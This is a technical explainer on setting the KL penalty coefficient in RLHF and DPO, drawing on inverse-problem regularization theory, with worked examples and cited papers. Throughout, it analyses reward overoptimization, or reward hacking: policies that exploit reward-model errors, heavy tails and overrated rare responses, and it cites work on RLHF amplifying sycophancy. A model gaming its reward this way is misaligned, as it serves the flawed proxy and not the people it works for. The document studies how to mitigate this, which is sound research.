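In an inverse problem, the user can estimate roughly how well the true solution fits the data from the noise level. As a starting point for this, the general definition in *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes* (Lorenz and Worliczek, 2012) requires any measure of misfit to be zero when the predicted data equal the observed data.

The proxy reward has no such reference point. Its zero is arbitrary, and nobody knows what score the ideal policy would get. A developer could get a misfit that is never negative by subtracting the expected score from the highest possible score. But finding the highest possible score would require searching all possible text, and the top-scoring text would probably be one that the reward model badly overrates.

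Human comparisons provide a residual, the reward model's error in predicting them. That residual cannot set β, because developers fit the reward model before they use β. DPO, which skips the reward model, has a similar problem. It scores a response y as β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). If β is halved, the log-ratios must double to give the same scores, and a sufficiently flexible policy can double them. With perfect optimization, the policy therefore fits the comparisons equally well at every β, so the fit cannot be used to choose β.

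### The error is in the objective

Tikhonov regularization works because its filter factors treat signal and noise differently. The KL penalty has no comparable filter. Writing the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, the formula for the tilted policy becomes

ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) = (true reward + error)/β − ln Z.

A larger β shrinks the influence of the true reward and of the error by the same factor. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of every long answer, whatever its quality. At β = 1, this error multiplies the ratio of a long answer's probability to that of an equally good short one by 1.6, relative to π₀. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by 148. A real quality advantage of 0.5 has the same effect, so no value of β removes the error and keeps the real advantage.

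*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that limiting the divergence still means maximizing a wrong objective, only over a smaller set of policies. It calls KL regularization a "last-resort hedge" and proposes instead correcting the reward for possible errors and then optimizing the corrected version.

Inverse-problem theory also covers errors outside the data. In the linear theory of perturbed operators, the matrix A is itself inexact. This theory is settled enough that *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) includes it in a library of formalized mathematics. Kirisits and colleagues also cover surrogate operators, which replace the physical model with one learned from examples. A learned reward is closer to these cases than to noisy measurements. However, the classical results assume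 a bound on the error in A and still rely on comparing the output of A with observed data.

### The error grows as the policy moves

The KL penalty protects against errors only to the extent that the affected responses are rare under π₀. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −3. The reference policy π₀ produces A and B about half the time each, and C once in a million times. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 3, an error of 6. The last column of the table shows the root-mean-square reward error over the responses each policy produces.

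| Policy | A | B | C | Typical reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.006 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.001% | 0.02 |
| Tilted, β = 0.3 | 96% | 3% | 0.15% | 0.23 |
| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 95% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 1.2 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 6.0 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but its typical error rises a thousandfold. Someone who measured that error on the reference policy's responses would conclude that the scores were almost perfect. In an ordinary inverse problem, the noise is in the data before anyone solves for x, so changing α does not affect it.

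Real reward models have the same weakness because their training data cover only some kinds of response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) justifies its KL penalty with cases where the preference model is more accurate on the reference policy's responses, for example because that policy generated the training data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds that limited data lead a reward model to overrate some responses, which policy optimization then exploits. Even when errors average zero, choosing the highest-scoring response favors those that are overrated. If 100 responses are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the top-scoring one is overrated by 2.5 standard deviations on average.

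The KL divergence measures distance from π₀, which may differ from distance from the reward model's training data. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) adds a second penalty for uncertainty in the reward, so that responses further from the data are penalized more. This addresses the problem more directly, but the developer then has to choose two coefficients. There are also theoretical bounds on reward error away from the training data, which depend on how far the policy moves.

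### Maximum-entropy inversion

No published work appears to cast preference fine-tuning as an inverse problem and use that field's rules to set β. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) comes closest, because it also interprets the tilted policy as a Bayesian update of π₀. In a Bayesian inverse problem, the noise variance would determine the strength of the evidence, but in fine-tuning β determines it, so the choice of β remains open.

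Two other papers have a looser connection. *Reinforcement-learning-based Algorithms for Optimization Problems and Applications to Inverse Problems* (2023) goes in the opposite direction, applying reinforcement learning to a linear inverse problem and showing that the average of its solutions equals the Tikhonov solution. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) learns from preferences, but "inverse" refers to recovering rewards from estimates of long-run value, and its regularization weight is an ordinary hyperparameter.

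The closest precedent with a working rule for the weight comes from physics. Quantum Monte Carlo simulations use random sampling to study many interacting particles. They produce correlations in imaginary time, a mathematical substitute for real time. Physicists usually want a spectrum instead, which describes how strongly the system responds at each frequency. Recovering the spectrum f from the simulated data b is called analytic continuation. The relation b = Af is linear and the matrix A is known exactly, but its singular values fall exponentially. *Connecting Tikhonov regularization to the maximum entropy method* (Ghanem and Koch, 2022) reports a test on 60 data points with 1% noise, in which ordinary least squares produced a useless spectrum.

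The maximum-entropy method minimizes

½χ² + α · Σ [fᵢ·ln(fᵢ/dᵢ) − fᵢ + dᵢ].

Here χ² is the sum of the squared residuals, with each residual first divided by its standard error. The vector d is the default model, the spectrum the physicist would expect without any data. When f and d have the same total, the penalty is α times an (unnormalized) KL divergence from d, so d corresponds to π₀.

The original version of the method, now called historic MaxEnt, sets α so that χ² equals the number of data points, m. For the true spectrum, each squared residual averages 1, so χ² has a mean of m and a standard deviation of √(2m). With 60 points, the mean is 60 and the standard deviation is about 11. Setting α this way applies the discrepancy principle with the expected size of the noise instead of an upper bound.

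Ghanem and Koch also check the assumed standard errors against the components with the smallest singular values, which are almost pure noise. If the standard errors are right, the average square of these components is close to 1.

The solution looks very much like a tilted policy:

fᵢ = dᵢ · exp(zᵢ/α),

where zᵢ is the rate at which raising fᵢ would improve the fit. But zᵢ depends on the residual, so it shrinks as the fit improves, and the pull away from the default model fades. The scores in the tilted policy do not depend on the policy. A response that scores 3 has the same pull however often the policy already produces it.

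Ghanem and Koch also connect the two kinds of penalty by noting that, close to the default model, the entropy penalty is approximately a Tikhonov penalty, ½·Σ(fᵢ − dᵢ)²/dᵢ. The same expansion applies to the KL divergence from π₀. If π₀ produces a response half the time and the new policy produces it 60% of the time, both the approximation and the exact divergence are about 0.020 nats. If the response's probability rises from 1% to 90%, the exact divergence is 3.8 nats but the approximation gives 40. Tikhonov theory is therefore a much better guide to small departures from π₀ than to large ones.

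Even with these advantages, physicists have not agreed on a rule for α. *Algorithms for optimized maximum entropy and diagnostic tools for analytic continuation* (2015) finds that the historic rule is very sensitive to bad estimates of the data's error and works only in ideal cases. One Bayesian alternative uses the most probable α, and another averages over all values of α, weighted by their probability. *ana_cont* (2021), a paper on a software package for analytic continuation, reports that both alternatives can produce spurious peaks. It offers another rule based on a kink in χ² as α varies.

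Preference fine-tuning would have much less information to work with. A physicist knows A exactly, has a standard error for each data point, and can run the simulation longer to get better data. The noise stays the same whichever spectrum the physicist tries. A typical reward model outputs a score without a standard error, and no judge has yet seen the responses that matter most.

### Penalize, cap or require

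Lorenz and Worliczek describe three ways to trade off fit against departure from the prior guess, all of which go back to the Russian founders of the field. Tikhonov regularization, the approach discussed so far, puts a weighted penalty on the departure. Ivanov regularization caps the departure and seeks the best fit, and Morozov regularization requires a certain fit and seeks the smallest departure.

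| Form | Set in advance | In preference fine-tuning | Useful prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov | weight on departure | fixed β | how much fit a unit of departure is worth |
| Ivanov | largest allowed departure | KL target (the budget K) | how far the true solution is from the prior guess |
| Morozov | required fit | reward target | the noise level |

When optimizing exactly over all possible policies, a KL penalty with fixed β, a KL budget and a reward target give the same family of solutions, because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and KL divergence is strictly convex. Without convexity, this equivalence can fail. Lorenz and Worliczek give an example with one unknown number, in which capping the departure from the prior guess gives the solution 0. The misfit has zero slope there, so any penalty, however small, moves the solution closer to the prior guess,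 and no α gives the capped solution. *Regularization of ill-posed problems with non-negative solutions* (2018) notes that the equivalence can also fail when the map from the unknown to the data is nonlinear. A language model's probabilities are a highly nonlinear function of its weights, so real training runs with a fixed β and with a KL target may produce different policies.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the Ivanov form, which maximizes expected reward under a cap on the KL divergence. A cap is easier to compare across reward models than β because it does not depend on the scale of the scores. But choosing the cap well requires knowing how far a good policy is from π₀.

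The Morozov form works well when the developer knows the required fit. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, look for the distribution closest to the original language model in which chosen features appear at chosen rates, such as a female character being mentioned in half the texts. The solution multiplies the original probability of a text by exp(λ) if it has the feature. If the original model mentions a female character in 10% of its texts, a target of 50% requires λ = ln 9, or about 2.2, and a divergence of 0.51 nats. This is the tilted policy with a reward of 1 for the feature and β = 1/λ, or about 0.46. The target determines β, so the developer doesn't have to try a range of values.

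Mixed forms are possible too. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training that maximizes some learned rewards, requires minimum levels of others, and keeps a KL penalty.

With a learned reward for overall quality, the right target is hard to know. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a version of a method by Moskovitz and colleagues that minimizes KL divergence while holding the proxy reward at a "proxy point", the value beyond which training should not push it. To find that value, the researchers first trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted the results against a gold reward model. The method therefore replaces the search for β with a search for a reward target, which requires gold reward scores that a developer usually lacks.

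## The best coefficient if the true reward were known

The true solution to the three-component inverse problem was known, so the best α could be calculated. The equivalent for preference fine-tuning is the β whose tilted policy has the highest expected true reward. A developer can't calculate this β, because that would require knowing the true reward of the policy's outputs at every β. Any rule for choosing β is still meant to find it, and its value depends on what kind of errors the reward model makes.

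### The zero-covariance condition

Let T(y) be the true reward of a response y and r(y) its proxy reward. At 1/β = 0 the tilted policy is the reference policy, and weakening the penalty means increasing 1/β. Taking the logarithm of the tilted policy and differentiating gives

d ln π*(y) / d(1/β) = r(y) − E[r],

where the expectation is over the responses of the tilted policy at the current β. Responses that score above the policy's current average gain probability, and those below it lose probability. Multiplying by T(y)·π*(y) and summing over all responses gives

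dE[T] / d(1/β) = E[T·(r − E[r])] = Cov(T, r).

Weakening the penalty helps as long as true and proxy reward have a positive covariance among the policy's own outputs, and hurts once the covariance is negative. If the best β is neither zero nor infinite, the covariance at that β must be zero, which means that outputs with higher proxy reward are no longer better on average.

Putting r in place of T shows that the proxy reward rises at the rate Var(r), which is never negative. Overoptimization is therefore the range of β where the covariance is below zero. The KL divergence K rises at the rate Var(r)/β, so the gain in true reward per nat is

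dE[T] / dK = β · Cov(T, r) / Var(r).

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of true reward from proxy reward. An extra nat of KL divergence raises proxy reward by β and true reward by β times this slope.

With many prompts, the condition applies to the average of the covariances within each prompt. A reward model that gives high scores to easy prompts may look well correlated with quality across a data set, but correlation that comes from differences between prompts doesn't help the policy choose between responses to the same prompt. A single β also applies to every prompt, including some where the covariance is already negative.

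*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition for soft best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and picks one at random, favoring high scores. Its HedgeTune algorithm looks for the setting that meets this condition, using responses that have both a proxy and a true score.

A β at which the covariance is zero may not be the best one, because it could be a minimum or a lower peak. The expected true reward can have several turning points as β varies, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. Suppose four responses have proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and each is rarer under π₀ than the one before by a rapidly growing factor. As β falls, each response in turn becomes the most likely, so the expected true reward rises, falls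 and rises again. The expected true reward has a single peak if the true reward first rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases.

### A four-response example

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −3. The reward model is right about the three common responses but overrates the rare one, D, by 7.

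| β | Share of D | Proxy reward | True reward | Covariance | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference) | 1% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 1.77 | 5.6% | 1.22 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.78 | 0.61 | −1.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 3.31 | −1.55 | −2.18 | 2.87 |

The best β is about 1.77. As β is lowered to that value, the policy gains more by moving from A to C than it loses by producing D more often. Lowering β further loses more than it gains, and by β = 1.04 the policy is no better than the reference policy.

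The covariance between the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy π₀ does not predict this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how often a tilted policy agrees with a user's false belief, but their formulas apply to any property of a response. For large β, the property's mean changes by approximately its covariance with the proxy reward under π₀, divided by β. In the example, this approximation gives a true reward of 0.74 at β = 5, which is correct, and 1.12 at β = 1, where the actual value is 0.61. The exact formula replaces r with exp(r/β) in the covariance and divides by the normalizing constant Z instead of β. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change as β falls.

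This reward model is excellent by the usual measure, pairwise accuracy. When two different responses are drawn from π₀, it ranks them correctly 97% of the time, compared with the 72% reported for InstructGPT's reward model. It is wrong only in comparisons that involve D.

The best β also depends heavily on how rare D is. If its reference probability is 0.001 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to A, the best β falls to 0.76. The true reward there is 1.30, and the best KL budget is 0.62 nats, four times larger. These two cases would be hard to tell apart by sampling. A hundred responses from π₀ would include no D 37% of the time if its probability is 0.01 and 90% of the time if it is 0.001.

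Underestimating a reward by the same amount would do almost no damage. Suppose D has a true reward of 3, but the reward model gives it −4. As β falls, the policy stops producing D and moves toward always producing C, so the true reward rises steadily to 2. The policy misses the best response, but no value of β makes it worse than the reference policy.

### Independent error

If the error is independent of the true reward under π₀, the expected true reward does not peak as β falls. The proxy reward is the true reward plus the error, so exp(r/β) splits into exp(T/β) times exp(error/β), and tilting acts on each part separately. If both factors have finite averages, the expected true reward at a given β is the same as with a perfect reward model, and the error only adds divergence. The covariance of the true and proxy rewards is the variance of the true reward, which is positive as long as the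 policy's outputs still differ in quality.

The formulas are simplest when both parts have a normal (Gaussian) distribution under π₀. Let the true reward have mean 0 and variance τ², and the error mean 0 and variance ν². The proxy reward then has variance σ² = τ² + ν², and under the tilted policy

expected proxy reward = σ²/β,

expected true reward = τ²/β,

KL = σ²/(2β²).

Both rewards grow without limit as β falls toward zero, so there is no best β. With a divergence budget of K, the true reward is (τ²/σ)·√(2K). Suppose the proxy reward has variance 1, and half of that variance is error. At β = 0.5, the policy has a proxy reward of 2, a true reward of 1 and a divergence of 2 nats. At β = 0.1, these become 10, 5 and 50 nats. The proxy reward in this example is always twice the true reward, but lowering β still increases the true reward.

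Without the independence assumption, there is still no peak as long as the two rewards are jointly Gaussian. Tilting then shifts their averages but leaves their variances and covariance unchanged. If the covariance is positive under π₀, a smaller β is always better, and if it is negative, the best policy is π₀.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a similar argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to interpret their experiments with a gold reward model. If the error were independent and Gaussian, the true reward should rise by τ²/σ² for every unit of proxy reward. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so the error couldn't have been both. They attributed most of the decline to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where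 it helps.

The Gaussian case does have a best β if divergence is harmful in itself, for instance because the policy's answers become less varied. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, judge a policy by its true reward minus a KL penalty. If the penalty is c units of true reward per nat, the formulas above give a best β of c·σ²/τ². This equals c with a perfect reward model and 2c if half of the proxy's variance is error. The rule would be convenient because it depends on the error only through its size, but it also requires a value for c and a distribution that stays Gaussian far into the tail. At β = 0.1 in the numerical example, the average output scores 10 standard deviations above the reference average, while the highest score among 30,000 responses sampled from π₀ would be only about 4 above it.

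Light tails alone are not enough to make stronger optimization safe. A distribution has a light tail, roughly speaking, if the chance of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state that the true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero if it has no upper bound and the error is independent of it, with light tails for both. They also describe a case where the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but is not independent. The true reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Nearly all of the highest scores then go to mediocre responses with lucky errors. As β goes to zero, the true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (They give the limit as 0 for a policy that keeps only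 responses above a rising score threshold. It should be 1 there too, because among responses with equally noisy scores, the better ones are still more likely to pass.)

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, the chance of exceeding x is larger than e^(−tx) once x is large enough. Kwa and colleagues' main result is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π₀ and has a finite mean, then for any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a policy whose expected proxy reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from π₀ is below ε.

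The proof constructs such a policy by taking all responses that score above some threshold t and scaling up their probabilities by a common factor until they make up a share c/t of the output, for a fixed number c. Since each scores more than t, they contribute more than c to the expected reward. The divergence is roughly (c/t)·ln(1/q), where q is their original share. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

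Suppose, for example, that the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Responses scoring above 10,000 make up one in a trillion outputs of π₀, and their average score is 15,000. A policy that produces them 0.1% of the time gains 15 in expected proxy reward with a KL divergence from π₀ of only 0.02 nats. If the threshold is a million and the share is 0.001%, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

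The true reward hardly changes, because 99.9% or more of the outputs come from nearly the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward is light-tailed under π₀, its gain must go to zero as the divergence does. They call unlimited proxy reward with no true gain "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The result holds even if the error is not independent of the true reward, but it assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it normally does in RLHF.

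No choice of β can fix a heavy-tailed proxy reward. The average of exp(r/β) over π₀ is infinite for every β, so the normalizing constant Z is infinite, the tilted policy does not exist, and the penalized objective has no upper limit. Capping the KL divergence doesn't help either, because policies within any positive limit can have arbitrarily high proxy rewards. Kwa and colleagues caution that these low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so which policy training reaches depends on the training dynamics.

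A real language model has a limited response length, so it has finitely many possible responses and a highest possible score. Its rewards therefore cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, and a tilted policy always exists. The theorem is still a useful approximation if scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern over a wide enough range.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for such a pattern in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens included an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens are a much less realistic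 reference policy than a chat model.

Sampling can't reach the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored about 1.9 above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. With normally distributed scores, the same divergence could raise the average reward by about five standard deviations. The search found nothing like the theorem's enormous rewards at small KL divergence, though it covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

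These measurements are of the proxy reward, not its error. A light-tailed proxy reward suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy tail in the error would have to cancel with one in the true reward. But the error may still depend on the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably does. They think this dependence probably explains why Gao's group observed overoptimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

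In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise note that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores with β = 1. The transformation preserves the ranking of responses, so the reward model's accuracy on comparisons stays the same. They used a stronger reward model in place of the true reward. As the policy moved away from π₀, this gold reward rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

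They then replaced the KL divergence with Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, which penalize large increases in a response's probability more heavily. The gold reward mostly rose and leveled off. The difference arises because the optimal policy under KL multiplies a response's probability by an exponential function of its score, while under the Rényi divergence of order 2 the multiplier grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold. The same contrast appeared when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses directly, so optimization may also produce heavy tails that ordinary samples would not reveal.

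### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of where the errors are. They define the true reward as a response's rank among the reference policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume that the reward model only rearranges these ranks. The proxy rewards then have the same distribution whatever the errors, so a given β always produces the same KL divergence. The expected true reward is a weighted average in which a response with proxy reward u has weight exp(u/β). Their formula gives these values for three reward models:

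| Reward model | β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | β = 0.02 (2.9 nats) | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Order reversed within the top 10% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Order reversed within the bottom 90% | 0.64 | 0.97 | 1 |

Errors in the bottom 90% do much more harm at β = 0.1 than at β = 0.02, because 37% of the policy's outputs come from there at β = 0.1 and fewer than 1% at β = 0.02. At β = 0.02, a reward model that gets only the top tenth right is therefore almost as good as a perfect one. When the errors are in the top tenth, the true reward reaches a shallow peak of about 0.925 near β = 0.037. It declines only mildly as β falls further, because even the worst response in the top tenth is better than 90% of what π₀ produces. The decline was severe in the four-response example because the top-scoring response was the worst of all.

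An experiment by the same researchers supports the emphasis on top responses. They rewarded a model for meeting written criteria, and had another model refine the criteria by comparing two responses to each prompt. When both responses came from a strong model, the trained policy won 36.8% of comparisons with a stronger model on general prompts, and 33.5% when both came from a weaker model.

As in the earlier three-response example, average error on the reference policy's responses can be a poor guide to β. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a model in which π₀ produces good responses except for a small share ε of bad ones. The good ones have true and proxy reward 0, and the bad ones have true reward −1 but proxy reward γ. Under the tilted policy, bad responses make up half the output when

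β = γ / ln((1 − ε)/ε).

For γ = 1, bad responses take over at β = 0.22 if one response in a hundred is bad and at β = 0.07 if one in a million is. From the first case to the second, the reward model's mean squared error on π₀'s responses falls by a factor of 10,000, but this threshold falls only by a factor of three. The threshold is much more sensitive to γ, the score of the bad responses, since doubling γ doubles it.

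The choice of β thus matters most when true quality declines among the highest-scoring responses. The penalty must then be weak enough to use the reward model where it is right and strong enough to keep those responses rare. Adjusting β does not identify which responses they are. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same covariance formula for how much probability moves into a problematic region of responses, and notes that a stronger penalty slows this movement but is not guaranteed to stop it without information about the region.

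## Rules that use a known reward error

Morozov's discrepancy principle and the a priori rules both use the size of the error in the data. In preference fine-tuning, that error could be the noise in the judges' labels or the error in the reward model's scores. The label noise is easier to estimate, but it can't determine β.

### Matching the label noise

The discrepancy principle carries over most directly to direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the labels themselves. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on the tilted policy, which is the only optimum of the penalized objective for any β above zero, as *EXACT* (2026) proves in a few lines. Solving the tilted policy's formula for the reward gives

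r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·ln Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two scores. DPO therefore uses h(y) = β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a judge preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

ln(1 + exp(−(h(y₁) − h(y₂)))),

and training adjusts the policy to make the average loss as small as possible.

Judges disagree, so even perfect reward scores give some prediction loss. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, no prediction can have an average loss below 0.58 nats, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%. Applied literally, the discrepancy principle would choose the largest β at which the trained policy's loss reaches this minimum.

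An unrestricted policy, however, reaches the lowest possible loss at every β, because the tilted policy for the best-fitting scores r reproduces their differences exactly. If π₀ produces A and B equally often, the best DPO policy produces A 52% of the time at β = 10 and 99.995% of the time at β = 0.1, and the loss is 0.58 both times. There is therefore no largest β that reaches the minimum, and the policy approaches π₀ as β increases. Unlike the Tikhonov objective, the DPO loss has no penalty to balance against the fit, and β only converts log-ratios into scores.

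This is also true when there are few labels. With a single label per pair, an unrestricted policy can push the loss toward zero at any β by matching every label, including the noisy ones.

In real training, the final loss depends on β because a network can't represent every policy and training stops after a limited number of steps. But that dependence mostly reflects how far training got. In Kruzhilov's sweep, the policy barely changed at the smallest values of β, so the implied scores were close to zero and the loss must have stayed near the loss from random guessing. A discrepancy rule would reject those values because of undertraining, not label noise.

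β still affects quality. In the online DPO sweep in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the peak gold rating was 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002, with smoothed KL readings of 0.06 and 0.89, respectively.

### A rule from the size of the reward error

The error in the scores is more useful. The rule below is unpublished, but it follows in a few steps from standard inequalities.

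Let e(y) = r(y) − T(y) be the error, the proxy reward minus the true reward. Assume that it is sub-Gaussian with scale s under π₀, which means that for every number λ

E₀[exp(λ·(e − E₀[e]))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2),

where E₀ is the average over π₀'s responses. Roughly, large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Errors confined to an interval of width w always satisfy this with s = w/2.

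The rule also needs a comparison policy that the developer would be happy to match. K* is that policy's divergence from π₀. For example, a policy that produces only the best 1% of π₀'s responses has K* = ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The regret is how far the tilted policy π falls short of the comparison policy in expected true reward.

Because π is the optimum of the penalized objective, the comparison policy (subscript c) can't beat it there, so

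E_c[r] − E_π[r] ≤ βK* − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

The tilted policy favors overrated responses, but a standard inequality by Donsker and Varadhan limits how far its average error can rise. For any positive λ, the rise is at most KL(π ‖ π₀)/λ + λs²/2. Setting λ = 1/β gives

E_π[e] − E₀[e] ≤ β·KL(π ‖ π₀) + s²/(2β).

The reward model may also underrate the comparison policy's responses. The same inequality, with the best choice of λ, limits this to s·√(2K*). Adding the three bounds cancels the KL terms and leaves

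regret ≤ βK* + s²/(2β) + s·√(2K*).

The first two terms correspond to the bias and the amplified noise in Tikhonov regularization. A stronger penalty keeps the policy from reaching good responses, and a weaker one lets it exploit errors. Their sum is smallest at

β = s / √(2K*),

where the whole bound equals 2s·√(2K*). Like the a priori rule α = (δ/ρ)^(2/3), this formula needs the size of the error and a measure of how far the answer is from the prior guess. As s goes to zero, both β and s²/β go to zero, which mirrors the condition for convergence of an a priori rule.

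Suppose a tenth of π₀'s responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The comparison policy produces only good responses, so K* = ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

| Error scale s | β | Bound on regret | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | – | – | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
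| 0.2 | 0.093 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.117 | 1.07 | none |

When s is above 0.21, the bound no longer guarantees that the tuned policy is at least as good as π₀. More generally, if the true reward is sub-Gaussian with scale τ, no policy with divergence K* can improve on π₀ by more than τ·√(2K*). The regret bound exceeds this maximum, and so is uninformative, once the error's scale s is more than half of τ. In the example τ is 0.43, which gives the threshold of about 0.21.

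The rule also gives much stronger penalties than developers use. InstructGPT did best in OpenAI's human ratings with a β of about 0.01 to 0.02. With K* = 4.6 nats, the rule gives 0.02 only if s is 0.06, an error that would turn an even comparison into a 51.5–48.5 split. Even with K* = 50 nats, s would have to be as low as 0.2. Reward models surely have larger errors than these. The rule guards against the worst error of a given size, and like the discrepancy principle in the three-component example, it tends to smooth too much.

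If K* is known, the developer can get the same guarantee without knowing s by maximizing the proxy reward under a KL budget of K*. The comparison policy is within this budget, so its proxy reward can't exceed that of the chosen policy. The reward error contributes at most s·√(2K*) to the regret for each of the two policies, so the regret is again at most 2s·√(2K*).

The budget also prevents the policy from ending up far beyond K*, which can happen when training with β = s/√(2K*). In the Gaussian case, that β gives a divergence of K*σ²/s², where σ is the proxy reward's standard deviation. If s is half of σ, the divergence is four times that of the comparison policy, and an estimate of s made on π₀'s outputs is hard to trust for the responses the trained policy produces.

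### The scale is not the typical error

The four-response example from the previous section shows how much the choice of s matters. The reward model there is correct about A, B and C but overrates D by 7, and D makes up 1% of π₀'s responses. The error's standard deviation under π₀ is 0.70, but its sub-Gaussian scale is 2.29 because that definition accounts for the rare large error. The comparison policy here always produces C, the best response, so K* = ln(1/0.19), or 1.66 nats.

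| Value used for s | β | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, 0.70 | 0.38 | −2.50 |
| Sub-Gaussian scale, 2.29 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| Half the range of errors, 3.5 | 1.92 | 0.83 |
| (Best β) | 1.77 | 0.83 |

With the standard deviation, the rule leads to a policy that produces D 90% of the time. With either of the other two values, it comes close to the best β. The bound doesn't explain this success. With s = 2.29, it allows a regret of 8.3, but true rewards span only 5, from −3 to 2.

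If D's probability is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the standard deviation falls from 0.70 to 0.22, but the sub-Gaussian scale falls only to 1.88. The rule then gives β = 1.03 and a true reward of 1.23, compared with 1.30 at the best β. The sub-Gaussian scale is therefore a much better guide than the typical error, but a developer can't calculate it from a sample that contains no D.

### A regret bound for soft best-of-n

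A published bound has a similar shape. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study soft best-of-n, whose output approaches the tilted policy as the number of sampled responses, n, grows. For large n, with their coefficient converted to β, the regret relative to always giving the best response is at most

√ε · (√C_r + √C_T) + β·ln C_T.

Here C_T is 1 divided by the share of π₀'s responses that have the highest true reward, and C_r is the same for the highest proxy reward. A policy that produces only the truly best responses has a divergence of ln C_T, so the last term is βK* again. The quantity ε = β·ln E₀[exp(e²/β)] is an average squared error that gives extra weight to large errors. It approaches the ordinary mean squared error as β grows and the largest squared error as β goes to zero.

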